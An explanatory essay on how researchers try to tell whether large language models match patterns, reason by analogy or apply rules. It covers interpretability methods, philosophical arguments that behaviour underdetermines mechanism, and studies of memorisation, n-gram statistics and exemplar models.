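# Pattern-Matching, Analogy and Rules in Large Neural Networks: What Is Known and What Remains Unclear

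## The question, the networks and the ways of studying them

A large neural network is a computing system that learns a task from data by adjusting billions of numbers, instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models began as systems for continuing text, and they now write working software and prove theorems. Engineers can list every arithmetic operation such a network performs, but they mostly cannot tell whether it is matching its input to learned patterns, transferring relations from one case to another, or applying abstract rules.

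An experiment in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the disagreement. The researchers gave word puzzles to Llama3-70B, a language model that anyone can download. Each puzzle has three short lines, the last of them incomplete, such as "lamp river lamp", "stone carpet stone" and "ticket cloud". The right continuation here is "ticket", because the lines follow the pattern ABA. Other puzzles follow the pattern ABB, which would make the answer "cloud". The researchers drew the words at random from the model's vocabulary, so the lines were almost certainly not in its training data, and no learned association between "ticket" and "cloud" could help. The model completed 95% of the puzzles correctly.

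People explain such a success in three ways. Some call it pattern-matching and say the model continued the new line as it would continue the many lines in its training text that end with the word they began with. Others call it analogy and say the model saw that the last word repeats the first in the first two lines, then carried that relation over to the third. Still others say the model applied a rule, an operation such as "repeat the first item" that works the same way on any item. All three accounts predict "ticket", so the correct answer alone doesn't show which one is right.

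### How a language model works

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one version of Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a correction to every vector, so a vector that at first represents only its own token gradually comes to include information about the context. Researchers call the vector at a particular layer and position an activation.

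Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that then transforms the vector at each position separately.

An attention head works as follows. From the vector at each position i it computes three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and turns the results into positive shares that sum to one:

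aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query vector. The head's output at position i is the sum of the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its share aᵢⱼ. If one key fits the query much better than the rest, the output is close to a copy of the value at that key's position. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". A position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

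After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). To produce longer text, the program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the whole network again.

The weights of a network are the numbers that fix how it computes queries, keys, values and everything else. Training sets the weights, which, unlike the shares aᵢⱼ, do not change with the input. In next-token training, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a stretch of real text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts all the weights slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. Repeated over trillions of words, this produces a network that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies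 and on feedback from people who rank its answers. For the newer "reasoning models" they add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out many attempts at a problem and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* explains that programming and mathematics are convenient subjects for such training because code either runs or fails and a proof is either correct or not.

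A model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The word puzzle is one case. The model is not told beforehand whether the pattern is ABA or ABB, so it has to infer the pattern from the two finished lines and apply it within its activations. If the model uses an analogy or a rule to solve the puzzle, it has to appear in those activations.

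### Three questions about one system

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that one can ask three different questions about any system that processes information. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply these questions to language models. A cash register, one of Marr's examples, shows how the questions differ.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Word puzzle |
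| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | Which function does the system compute? | The sum of the prices | The missing word, given the lines so far |
| Algorithmic | By which representations and steps? | Decimal digits, added from right to left with carrying | Disputed |
| Implementation | In what physical or numerical form? | Gears or transistors | Weights and activations, on computer chips |

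Two cash registers can print the same totals but add in different ways. A child adding with a pencil can follow the same steps as a machine, even though the two have no parts in common.

The dispute over patterns, analogies and rules concerns the algorithmic level, but much of the public argument mistakenly addresses other levels. "It only predicts the next token" describes what training rewarded. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer from this that a network cannot reason, since a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. "It is all matrix multiplication" is also true, but it describes the implementation level, and a network that applied rules would also do so by matrix multiplication.

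In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the training data and got networks that solved the same puzzle with different algorithms. They trained fairly small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. Some networks saw every word in both roles, A and B. Others saw each word in only one role, and could succeed by memorising which word went with which role. Both groups scored close to the maximum on new sequences of the kind they had trained on. But when Li and Webb overwrote the internal code for the role, the answer switched in 98% of cases in the first group and almost never in the second.

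A network's mechanism is the organised series of internal steps that turns an input into an output, and a circuit is the subset of components responsible for one behaviour. Marr's scheme fits networks less neatly than it fits cash registers, because an engineer chooses a register's steps before building it, whereas training produces a network's algorithm and its numerical form together. Ku and colleagues accept that networks blur the line between these two levels. Researchers have to work backwards from the numbers to the steps, and they have some freedom in how coarsely they describe those steps.

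### Four tools

A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Its designer picks an input on which rival accounts of the model predict different outputs. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun will give "is" a higher probability than "are", and a model that tracks the grammatical subject will do the reverse. Modern language models pass a wide range of tests like this one, according to Millière and Buckner. Passing this test rules out the nearest-noun shortcut, but not shortcuts that nobody thought to test.

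With the other tools, researchers look inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. To find out whether a model represents "keys" as plural, researchers collect its activations on many sentences, each labelled by whether its subject is singular or plural. They train the probe on some of the sentences and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the rest means the activations contain this information.

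A probe can recover a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. Activations are computed from the input and retain much of its information, whether or not it is needed, and a probe will pick up whatever is readable. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested an extreme case with artificial data, where probes recovered a property well above chance even when it varied at random and had no bearing on the network's task. To find out whether later layers use what a probe has found, one has to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

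Ablation does this most bluntly, by disabling a component. Researchers overwrite the component's activity with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation can also remove a piece of information. When researchers erased grammatical number from a model's activations, the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had relied on that information.

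Deleting information that a probe can read from a network sometimes has no effect on its accuracy. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to close nested brackets such as ([{}]). This requires finding the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Probes could read the nesting depth, meaning the number of brackets still open, from the activations. In the harder versions of the task, the probe's estimate had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth, but deleting the depth information did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from the closing position to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with roughly one point for a randomly chosen link. The network can therefore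 do the task without the depth information, but I would not take this as proof that depth is unused, and neither do Sharma and colleagues. A further experiment inside the attention computation suggested that depth plays some part in steering the head.

 

A similar gap appears in larger models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that tells true statements from false ones, split the probe's input into many separate features, and disabled selected groups of them. The features that lined up best with the probe were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Disabling features chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how active they were changed the answers in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as choosing by alignment alone.

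Ablation has a drawback of its own. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry many facts at once: that the text is English, that it concerns a certain landmark, that a location should follow. Knocking out a component can spoil the answer by damaging any of these. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. The procedure takes three runs:

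1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer of the first run, and see what comes out.

In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, transferring a single activation, taken from layer 20 at the word "Tower", changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". That activation was enough to carry the landmark's identity into the other sentence. The experiment can detect only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of the first prompt determines what it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence to locate where the model represents the language, and a version ending in "the country of" to locate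 where it selects which fact to recall.

Moving an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Moving an activation the other way tests whether the activation it replaces was necessary, and neither result implies the other.

### Where things stand in December 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in geometry. The researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed afterwards accept what the leading models can do but disagree about how they do it. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which is something between pattern-matching and reasoning but closer to pattern-matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that "the model is reasoning like a human would", but finds it more productive to discuss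 what models can do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants models to reach the right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in fields where a machine can't check the result.

Outside researchers cannot examine the internals of the strongest models, because the companies do not release the weights. They can still run behavioural tests on these models, but probes, ablation and patching require access to the activations. Published evidence about mechanisms therefore comes mostly from downloadable models such as Llama and from small networks that researchers train for the purpose. It is uncertain how much of this evidence applies to the leading systems, and the researchers in Quanta Magazine's account acknowledge this uncertainty about the failures found in smaller open models.

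The companies' own teams do have access, but they no longer put a complete account of the mechanisms first. Smith and seven colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a comparable change, largely to meet the needs of current safety work, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). One reason is that newer models write out less of their problem-solving. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, so people can learn less from reading its text.

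## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

Outside researchers have little evidence besides behaviour for how the strongest language models work. Logicians and psychologists have long asked how much behaviour can reveal about a mechanism, and a case far smaller than a language model can show the difficulty.

### Four ways to double a number

Suppose an engineer builds four systems from the same ten facts: 1 doubled is 2, 2 doubled is 4, and so on up to 10 doubled is 20.

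| System | Procedure | Input 7 | Input 7.5 | Input 12 | Input 1,001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Looks the input up in a table of the ten facts | 14 | no answer | no answer | no answer |
| B | Draws a straight line between the two nearest stored answers; below 1 or above 10, repeats the end value | 14 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| C | Multiplies by two | 14 | 15 | 24 | 2,002 |
| D | Multiplies by two up to 1,000, then returns 0 | 14 | 15 | 24 | 0 |

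The four agree on every whole number from 1 to 10, so a tester who tries only those numbers can't tell which system they are testing. The input 7.5 separates A from B and C, and 12 separates B from C. No input up to 1,000 separates C from D, so a tester could try a million fractions in that range, get a correct answer every time and still have no evidence against D.

An answer of 20 to the input 12 rules out C, but it doesn't show that the system stores neighbours and draws lines between them. Another system could store no facts at all, raise any input below 1 to 1, lower any input above 10 to 10, and double the result. Its answers would match B's on every possible input, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell the two apart.

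### The argument in general form

The toy case is an instance of an argument with three premises:

1. A tester can try only a finite number of inputs.
2. Any finite record of inputs and outputs fits many different functions.
3. Many different algorithms compute any one of those functions.

Behaviour alone does not determine which function a network computes or which algorithm it uses. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well.

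The first premise is easy to support. Llama3-70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹⁰² possible twenty-token prompts. The set of all possible inputs is finite because input length is limited, but nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of it.

The best-known example for the second premise comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 calculates that 68 + 57 is 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who asks why the answer isn't 5. Perhaps this person has always used "plus" to mean "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person had done before fits quus as well as it fits plus. System D applies the same construction to doubling. Kripke's sceptic also argues that no fact about the person's mind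 settles which operation they meant, a much stronger claim that the argument here doesn't depend on.

Any number of formulas can fit the same examples and give different answers for the next input. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer returns the inputs 1 to 5 unchanged but returns 126 for the input 6. It is computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. For each of the first five inputs, one bracket is zero, so the product is zero; at 6 the product is 120. The same construction works for doubling. The function 2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − 10) correctly doubles the numbers 1 to 10 whatever the value of c, but each value of c gives a different answer for 11.

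Flanagan's example also illustrates the third premise. The programmer reveals that the computer's last step is really + (2n − n), not + n. The computer still gives the same output for every input, but it goes through different steps. Buller calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input. They are strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and occur in the same order. For any computable function, there are indefinitely many procedures that are weakly but not strongly equivalent, and we cannot tell from the outputs alone which one a system uses.

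In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. Each incoming symbol moves the machine to a new state, and each state has its own output. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given exactly the same results, although some further experiment would tell the two apart. For example, the other machine could be a copy of the first with an added counter that changes the outputs after it has run for as long as the original experiment lasted.

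Further experiments don't always help to tell mechanisms apart. A machine needs only two states to report whether it has received an odd or an even number of pulses. Another machine, with four states, could count the pulses in cycles of four and give the same reports, and no experiment of any length would distinguish it from the first. Moore found that a long enough experiment can determine a machine's input-output behaviour if the experimenter knows in advance how many states the machine can have, and the machine can get from any state to any other. For a network with billions of weights, such an experiment would be impossibly long.

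### Pictures, descriptions and stored conversations

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s when they argued about mental imagery. Some held that people imagine a scene in a picture-like format, others that they hold an abstract description of it. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) argued that behavioural experiments could not decide between the two views. An experiment always tests a format together with the processes that operate on it, and two different formats can produce the same behaviour if the processes also differ.

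The proof is short. Take a picture theory with three processes: E encodes a stimulus as a picture, T transforms one picture into another, and R turns the final picture into a response. Let f be a translation from pictures into descriptions that gives different pictures different descriptions and that a computer could reverse. Now define three processes for a description theory, where the operation furthest to the right comes first:

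E* = f∘E,  T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹,  R* = R∘f⁻¹

In the full sequence, each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so R*∘T*∘E* = R∘T∘E and the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

Anderson applied this point to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people judged whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture theory, people rotate a grid of dots in small steps until the letter is upright. In the description theory, they hold in mind a list of lines and angles, and change the number that gives the letter's orientation in small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to judge a letter that is tilted further. Anderson considered small changes to a number no more arbitrary than small rotations of a picture.

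Anderson's result assumes that a reversible function relates the states of the rival theories. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, listed this assumption among five fallacies in Anderson's argument. The assumption does limit the result, because it makes the mimic's steps correspond one to one with the original's. If T* counts as a single step, the two theories are therefore strongly equivalent by Buller's definition. Anderson's proof leaves open the format in which a system stores its information, but it doesn't make looking up an answer in a table equivalent to multiplying. A and C differ in their steps, so the argument about them rests on the simpler fact that different procedures can compute the same function.

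In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block extended the point to whole conversations. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies make sense. The list is enormous but finite. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After each new sentence from the person, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that match the whole exchange so far. It can converse sensibly about anything for an hour, yet Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand.

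Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine in Block's argument shows its lack of intelligence through its linguistic behaviour, not through the nature of its internal processes. They disagree mostly about what intelligence is. On either view, lookup could in principle produce an hour of sensible replies.

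Anderson thought experiments could still be useful despite this kind of argument. Many models will make different predictions from the one under test, and an experiment that refutes a model also refutes every model equivalent to it. The inputs 7.5 and 12 ruled out candidates in this way. The main objections to the underdetermination argument are attempts to rule out more candidates by size, simplicity or finer measurements.

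### A full table would not fit

Block considered the objection that such a machine is impossibly large. On a rough estimate, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour-long conversation holds about a hundred of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence. This reply doesn't help explain how an existing network works, because that network has to fit on real chips.

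A network that correctly adds randomly chosen pairs of whole numbers below 10¹⁰ can't be looking up complete sums. There are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of these numbers, and each answer takes up to about 34 bits, so the full table would need over 10²¹ bits. The 70 billion weights of Llama3-70B, at 16 bits each, come to about 10¹² bits, roughly three billion times too few. The training text is also too small. Even if each of ten trillion tokens were a separate sum, they would cover only one pair in ten million.

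Millière and Buckner similarly argue that language models in general are not literally machines of Block's kind, because they produce text absent from their training data and researchers have found a limit to how much they can memorise.

This counting argument rules out full tables, but not compact shortcuts. For example, a procedure could add column by column and check only the three columns to the right to decide whether a carry comes in. It goes wrong only when the digits in each of those three columns sum to 9 and a carry arrives from further right, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1. On random pairs below 10¹⁰ that happens about three times in a thousand, so the shortcut has a slightly better than even chance of adding 200 random pairs without an error.

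Block saw the same gap in conversation. A program could combine a fairly small stock of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist in two hundred lines of code. Weizenbaum's program looked for ranked keywords. If someone typed a sentence about a father, it replied with one of its prepared remarks about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

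Anyone who rules out a lookup table on grounds of size is already relying on more than behaviour, because the number of weights in a network is a fact about its internal structure. Block made this point against a proposal to define intelligence as sensible conversation achieved without an explosive search. The extra condition concerns the machine's internal processing, so anyone who adds it concedes that behaviour is not enough.

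### Simple in which language?

Most people would still bet on C over D, because D contains an exception at 1,000 that none of the ten facts requires. Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the same data, and this habit works well. But applying it here requires a measure of simplicity.

Suppose a language has no word for doubling but has a basic verb, "dop", for what D does. Then D is just "dop n", while C becomes "dop n up to 1,000, and n + n above that", so the exception is now in C instead of D. Kolmogorov complexity, a standard mathematical measure, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. Mathematicians have proved that changing the programming language alters this length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. That amount hardly matters for very long data, but the programs for C and D differ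 by only a few symbols, so changing the language can change which one is shorter.

For a neural network, the natural language would be whatever operations its architecture makes cheap. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. A network computes C with a single weight and none of these units. It computes B with two of them:

B(n) = 2 + 2·max(0, n − 1) − 2·max(0, n − 10)

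Adding two units to the doubling weight is also enough to reproduce D on whole numbers. By this count, C is the simplest, but B, which looked like a record of stored examples, is about as complex as D, which looked like a rule with a flaw.

Buller adds that the simplest procedure may not be the real one. In a memory experiment by Sternberg (1966), people saw a list of one to six digits and then had to decide whether another digit had been on it. The efficient method is to go through the list and stop at a match. Reaction times grew with the length of the list but didn't depend on the digit's position in it, which suggests that people searched to the end even after finding a match. Choosing the more efficient theory on principle would have been a mistake. Training may well favour some kinds of mechanism in networks, but researchers have to find out which by experiment.

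### Timing, errors and probabilities

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied to Anderson in 1979 that psychologists can study how long people take and what errors they make, as well as their final answers. Suppose one person doubles a number by counting up from it one at a time, and another does it digit by digit. Their answers agree, but the first person should take about a hundred times as long to double 400 as to double 4, and the second only slightly longer.

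Anderson had anticipated the point about timing. If the mimicking theory's operations are too slow, the theorist can assume that they run faster, and in 1978 nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. Anderson did grant that a theory loses credibility if it can match the data only by supposing that people don't use all the processing power they have. Buller goes further, arguing that timing evidence can decide between computational theories only if kinds of computational state correspond to kinds of brain state. Without a link of this kind, a long delay might be due to more steps or to the same number of slower steps.

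Timing is much less useful as evidence of mechanism in a transformer, at least within a single token, because a standard transformer sends every token through the same number of layers. For prompts of equal length, it therefore uses the same amount of computation for an easy sum as for a hard one. Models that write out their working produce more tokens on harder problems, but those tokens may not reflect the computation behind the answer.

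The fixed number of layers also helps, because it limits how many sequential steps a model can take before producing the next token. Llama3-70B has 80 layers. If each layer could advance a count by one, the model could not double 400 within a single token by counting on, which would take 400 steps. Anderson could assume that a hypothetical mimic runs as fast as necessary, but we can't assume that a network has more layers than it does. Millière and Buckner note that complexity theorists have used this kind of reasoning to prove that, under stated assumptions, transformers cannot solve some problems without changes to their architecture or to how people run them. These limits still leave a great many algorithms that an 80-layer model could be using.

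Error patterns are still just as useful for telling mechanisms apart. A network that uses the three-column shortcut should make mistakes on sums with long runs of columns that add up to 9, and answer other sums correctly. If a network's errors fall on just those sums, the shortcut is a serious candidate. If the network gets them right, a tester can rule out the shortcut and any other mechanism that fails on the same sums.

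A person gives one answer, but a downloadable model also gives probabilities for the other possible answers, which is evidence psychologists never had. Suppose two models both answer "24" when asked to double 12. One puts nearly all its probability on 24, and the other puts a third of it on 20. A tester who looked only at the answers would miss that the second model's runner-up is what B would return. Probabilities describe a model's function in much finer detail than answers do, so fewer compact mechanisms fit them. But they are still outputs, and two different mechanisms could in principle agree on every one of them.

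### Failure is ambiguous too

A system that returns 0 when asked to double 1,001 may still have the rule for doubling. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion, when limits of memory, attention or output also play a part. People who know English well still lose track of very long sentences.

Millière and Buckner apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models. A model can succeed without the competence because the test questions were in its training data or because a superficial cue happened to correlate with the right answers. It can also fail despite having the competence, because of a feature of the task unrelated to the ability being tested.

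Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that many comparisons put machines and people under different constraints and then attribute the difference in their performance to a difference in ability. Image classifiers, for instance, have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that a picture is only static. They sometimes label what looks like static as a familiar object, and critics take this as proof that they don't see as people do. When experimenters gave people the same forced choice, however, the people often picked the machine's label.

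In *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (2024), Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested the same abilities in language models in a more and a less demanding way. For analogies and reasoning problems, the model had to write out the answer in the more demanding version, but in the less demanding one it only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the other options. For grammar, the more demanding version was to ask the model which of two sentences was better, and the less demanding one was to compare the probabilities it gave them. Models did worse on the more demanding versions, and the gap was larger for smaller models and those with less training, so a tester who used only the more demanding versions would have underrated the small models most.

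The distinction between competence and performance can be abused, since a defender can blame any failure on performance so that no evidence counts against a claim of competence. Hu and Frank's method offers a check. Anyone who blames a failure on an extra demand should be able to name that demand, remove it without changing the problem, and show that the model then fails less.

This check cannot determine how System D works. Its program might contain an explicit rule that returns 0 for inputs above 1,000. Or it might double every input, as C does, but store the result in a register that resets to 0 when the result exceeds 2,000. Both versions give the same output for every input, so telling them apart requires changing the system's internals. With a larger register, the second version would double 1,001, but the first would still return 0.

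Deciding what a system computes takes some judgement. *Marr's Three Levels* observes that an adder that overflows only at enormous numbers still counts as an adder, while one that overflows at anything above 7 probably doesn't, and that there may be no general answer for the cases in between. Kripke pointed out that a machine's odd output counts as a malfunction only relative to what its designer meant it to compute. With a pocket calculator, we can ask the designer. But nobody specified a procedure for addition when training a language model, so when the model gets a sum wrong, there is no design we can check to see whether it misapplied a rule or never had one.

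## What pattern-matching can mean

People who call a language model a pattern-matcher may mean anything from looking up stored answers to applying a template to words the model has never seen. These mechanisms treat new inputs differently, so evidence against one may not count against another. The ABA puzzle is a convenient test case because only some kinds of pattern-matching could produce the right answer. Llama3-70B was given "lamp river lamp", "stone carpet stone" and "ticket cloud", and correctly continued with "ticket".

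### Lookup

A lookup system can answer only the exact inputs it has stored, so it has no answer for a new line such as "ticket cloud". But language models store some of their training text word for word, which raises the question of how much they can hold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by compression. On their definition, a model has memorised a text to the extent that someone who has the model can write the text down in fewer bits:

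information stored about x = H(x) − H(x | model)

Here H(x) is the length of the shortest description of x, and H(x | model) is the shortest length when the model is also available. With ordinary text, some of the difference between the two comes from the model's general knowledge. For example, a model that can do arithmetic allows a shorter description of the value of 2¹⁰⁰, whether or not that number appeared in its training data. Morris and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on random tokens, which contain nothing general to learn. They drew sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. As they added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a network with a million weights can store about 5,000 sequences.

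The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and a different family of small transformers, and found about 0.8 bits per weight. Both figures measure what training achieved, so a better training method might store more. Still, capacity is far smaller than the training data. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion weights and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text.

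They also trained models on ordinary text with repeated passages removed. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then stored less about each one and began to generalise. Models trained on the largest datasets completed passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen.

Real training data repeat popular material, so a model might still store answers to common questions. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such answers in the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They estimated the influence of 5 million training documents on a given answer, meaning how much the answer's probability would change if each document had counted slightly more in training. Then they searched the 500 most influential documents for the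 answer itself.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The documents that most influenced answers to mathematics questions tended to demonstrate a method. For all 20 questions that asked for the slope of a line through two points, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for calculating slopes. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this correlation.

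Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models did not retrieve their mathematical answers. They examined only a sample of the training data, so they concede that rare documents elsewhere might contain those answers. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, yet the documents containing them ranked outside the top 500. This is good evidence that the models don't look up answers to simple mathematics. It doesn't show whether they imitate worked examples or apply a rule learned from them, since both would depend on documents that demonstrate the method.

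### Word-sequence counts

An n-gram model predicts the next word from how often short sequences occurred in its training text:

P(w | last n − 1 words) = count(last n − 1 words, then w) / count(last n − 1 words)

If the last few words never occurred together, the model backs off to a shorter sequence. After "ticket cloud" it would probably back off to "cloud" and predict a word that often follows it, such as "computing". The counts for "cloud" don't make "ticket" a more likely prediction, so such counts can't explain Llama3-70B's success.

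Counts do better on ordinary text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) took counts from 360 billion tokens and used them to predict the next token in new documents written by people. Counts of sequences of up to five tokens predicted 29% of the next tokens correctly. Using the longest recent sequence that occurred anywhere in the data, whatever its length, raised the figure to 47%.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely predictions based on n-gram counts match a transformer's. Nguyen trained a small transformer on children's stories and compared it with a family of count-based templates. The templates keep some of the last seven tokens, ignore others and let the rest stand for any word. After the words "Roxy loved to" in a story, for example, the best template accepted any word in place of "Roxy" and predicted "play", as the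 transformer did. The best template for each prediction agreed with the transformer's top choice 79% of the time, and 68% of the time for a larger model trained on Wikipedia.

Those percentages are high partly because Nguyen chose the template from several hundred candidates after seeing the transformer's prediction. A single fixed procedure that always used the longest matching sequence of up to seven tokens agreed with the transformer only 57% of the time. Nguyen calls the templates "descriptions, not explanations" because the method doesn't predict which template will fit next.

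Counts of short word sequences in the prompt can also describe a transformer's predictions well. In *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), transformers had to learn artificial languages from examples in the prompt. The large transformers learned something closer to local statistics than to the grammar that generated the examples. Their predictions differed on average by 0.21 from those of three-word counts and by 0.36 from the true probabilities of the language, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap.

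### Resemblance to stored examples

An exemplar-based system treats a new case like the stored cases it most resembles. Psychologists developed this idea to explain how people classify things. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that people's willingness to extend a property from one thing to another falls exponentially with the distance between them, a law that *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) traces into later models of similarity, including Robert Nosofsky's. In symbols, the similarity between a new case x and a stored example e is

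s(x, e) = exp(−c · d(x, e))

where d is the distance between them and c sets how fast similarity falls. The probability of an answer is its share of the total similarity:

P(A | x) = (sum of s(x, e) over examples with answer A) / (sum of s(x, e) over all examples)

Suppose a system has stored three verbs and must form the past tense of an invented one, "spling". Let d be the number of letters that must be added, deleted or changed to turn a stored verb into "spling", and let c be 1.

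| Stored verb | Past tense | Distance from "spling" | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sling | slung | 1 | 0.368 |
| cling | clung | 2 | 0.135 |
| splash | splashed | 3 | 0.050 |

The verbs in "-ung" make up (0.368 + 0.135) / 0.553 of the total similarity, so the system produces "splung" with a probability of 91%. The rule "add -ed" would give "splinged". If the new verb were five letters further from all three examples, every similarity would shrink by the same factor and the probability of "-ung" would still be 91%. A system of this kind can therefore assign as high a probability to its answer for a very strange input as for a familiar one.

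When the answers are numbers, an exemplar system can average the stored answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new one. A system that has stored the doubles of 1 to 10 would return about 18.8 for the input 12, and it could never return more than 20.

The evidence for Shepard's law comes from people, including the 605,019 human judgments of natural images in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023). The exact curve is less certain. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) points out that Nosofsky's model uses exp(−d) for some kinds of stimuli and a bell-shaped curve for others.

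Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view of language models that is close to the exemplar account. On this view, models interpolate, meaning that they mostly do well on inputs that lie among their training examples but do not generalise reliably beyond them. Sceptics point to cases where a superficial change to a task makes a model's performance collapse. These failures are also consistent with other accounts, so experiments that directly compare exemplars with rules are a better test.

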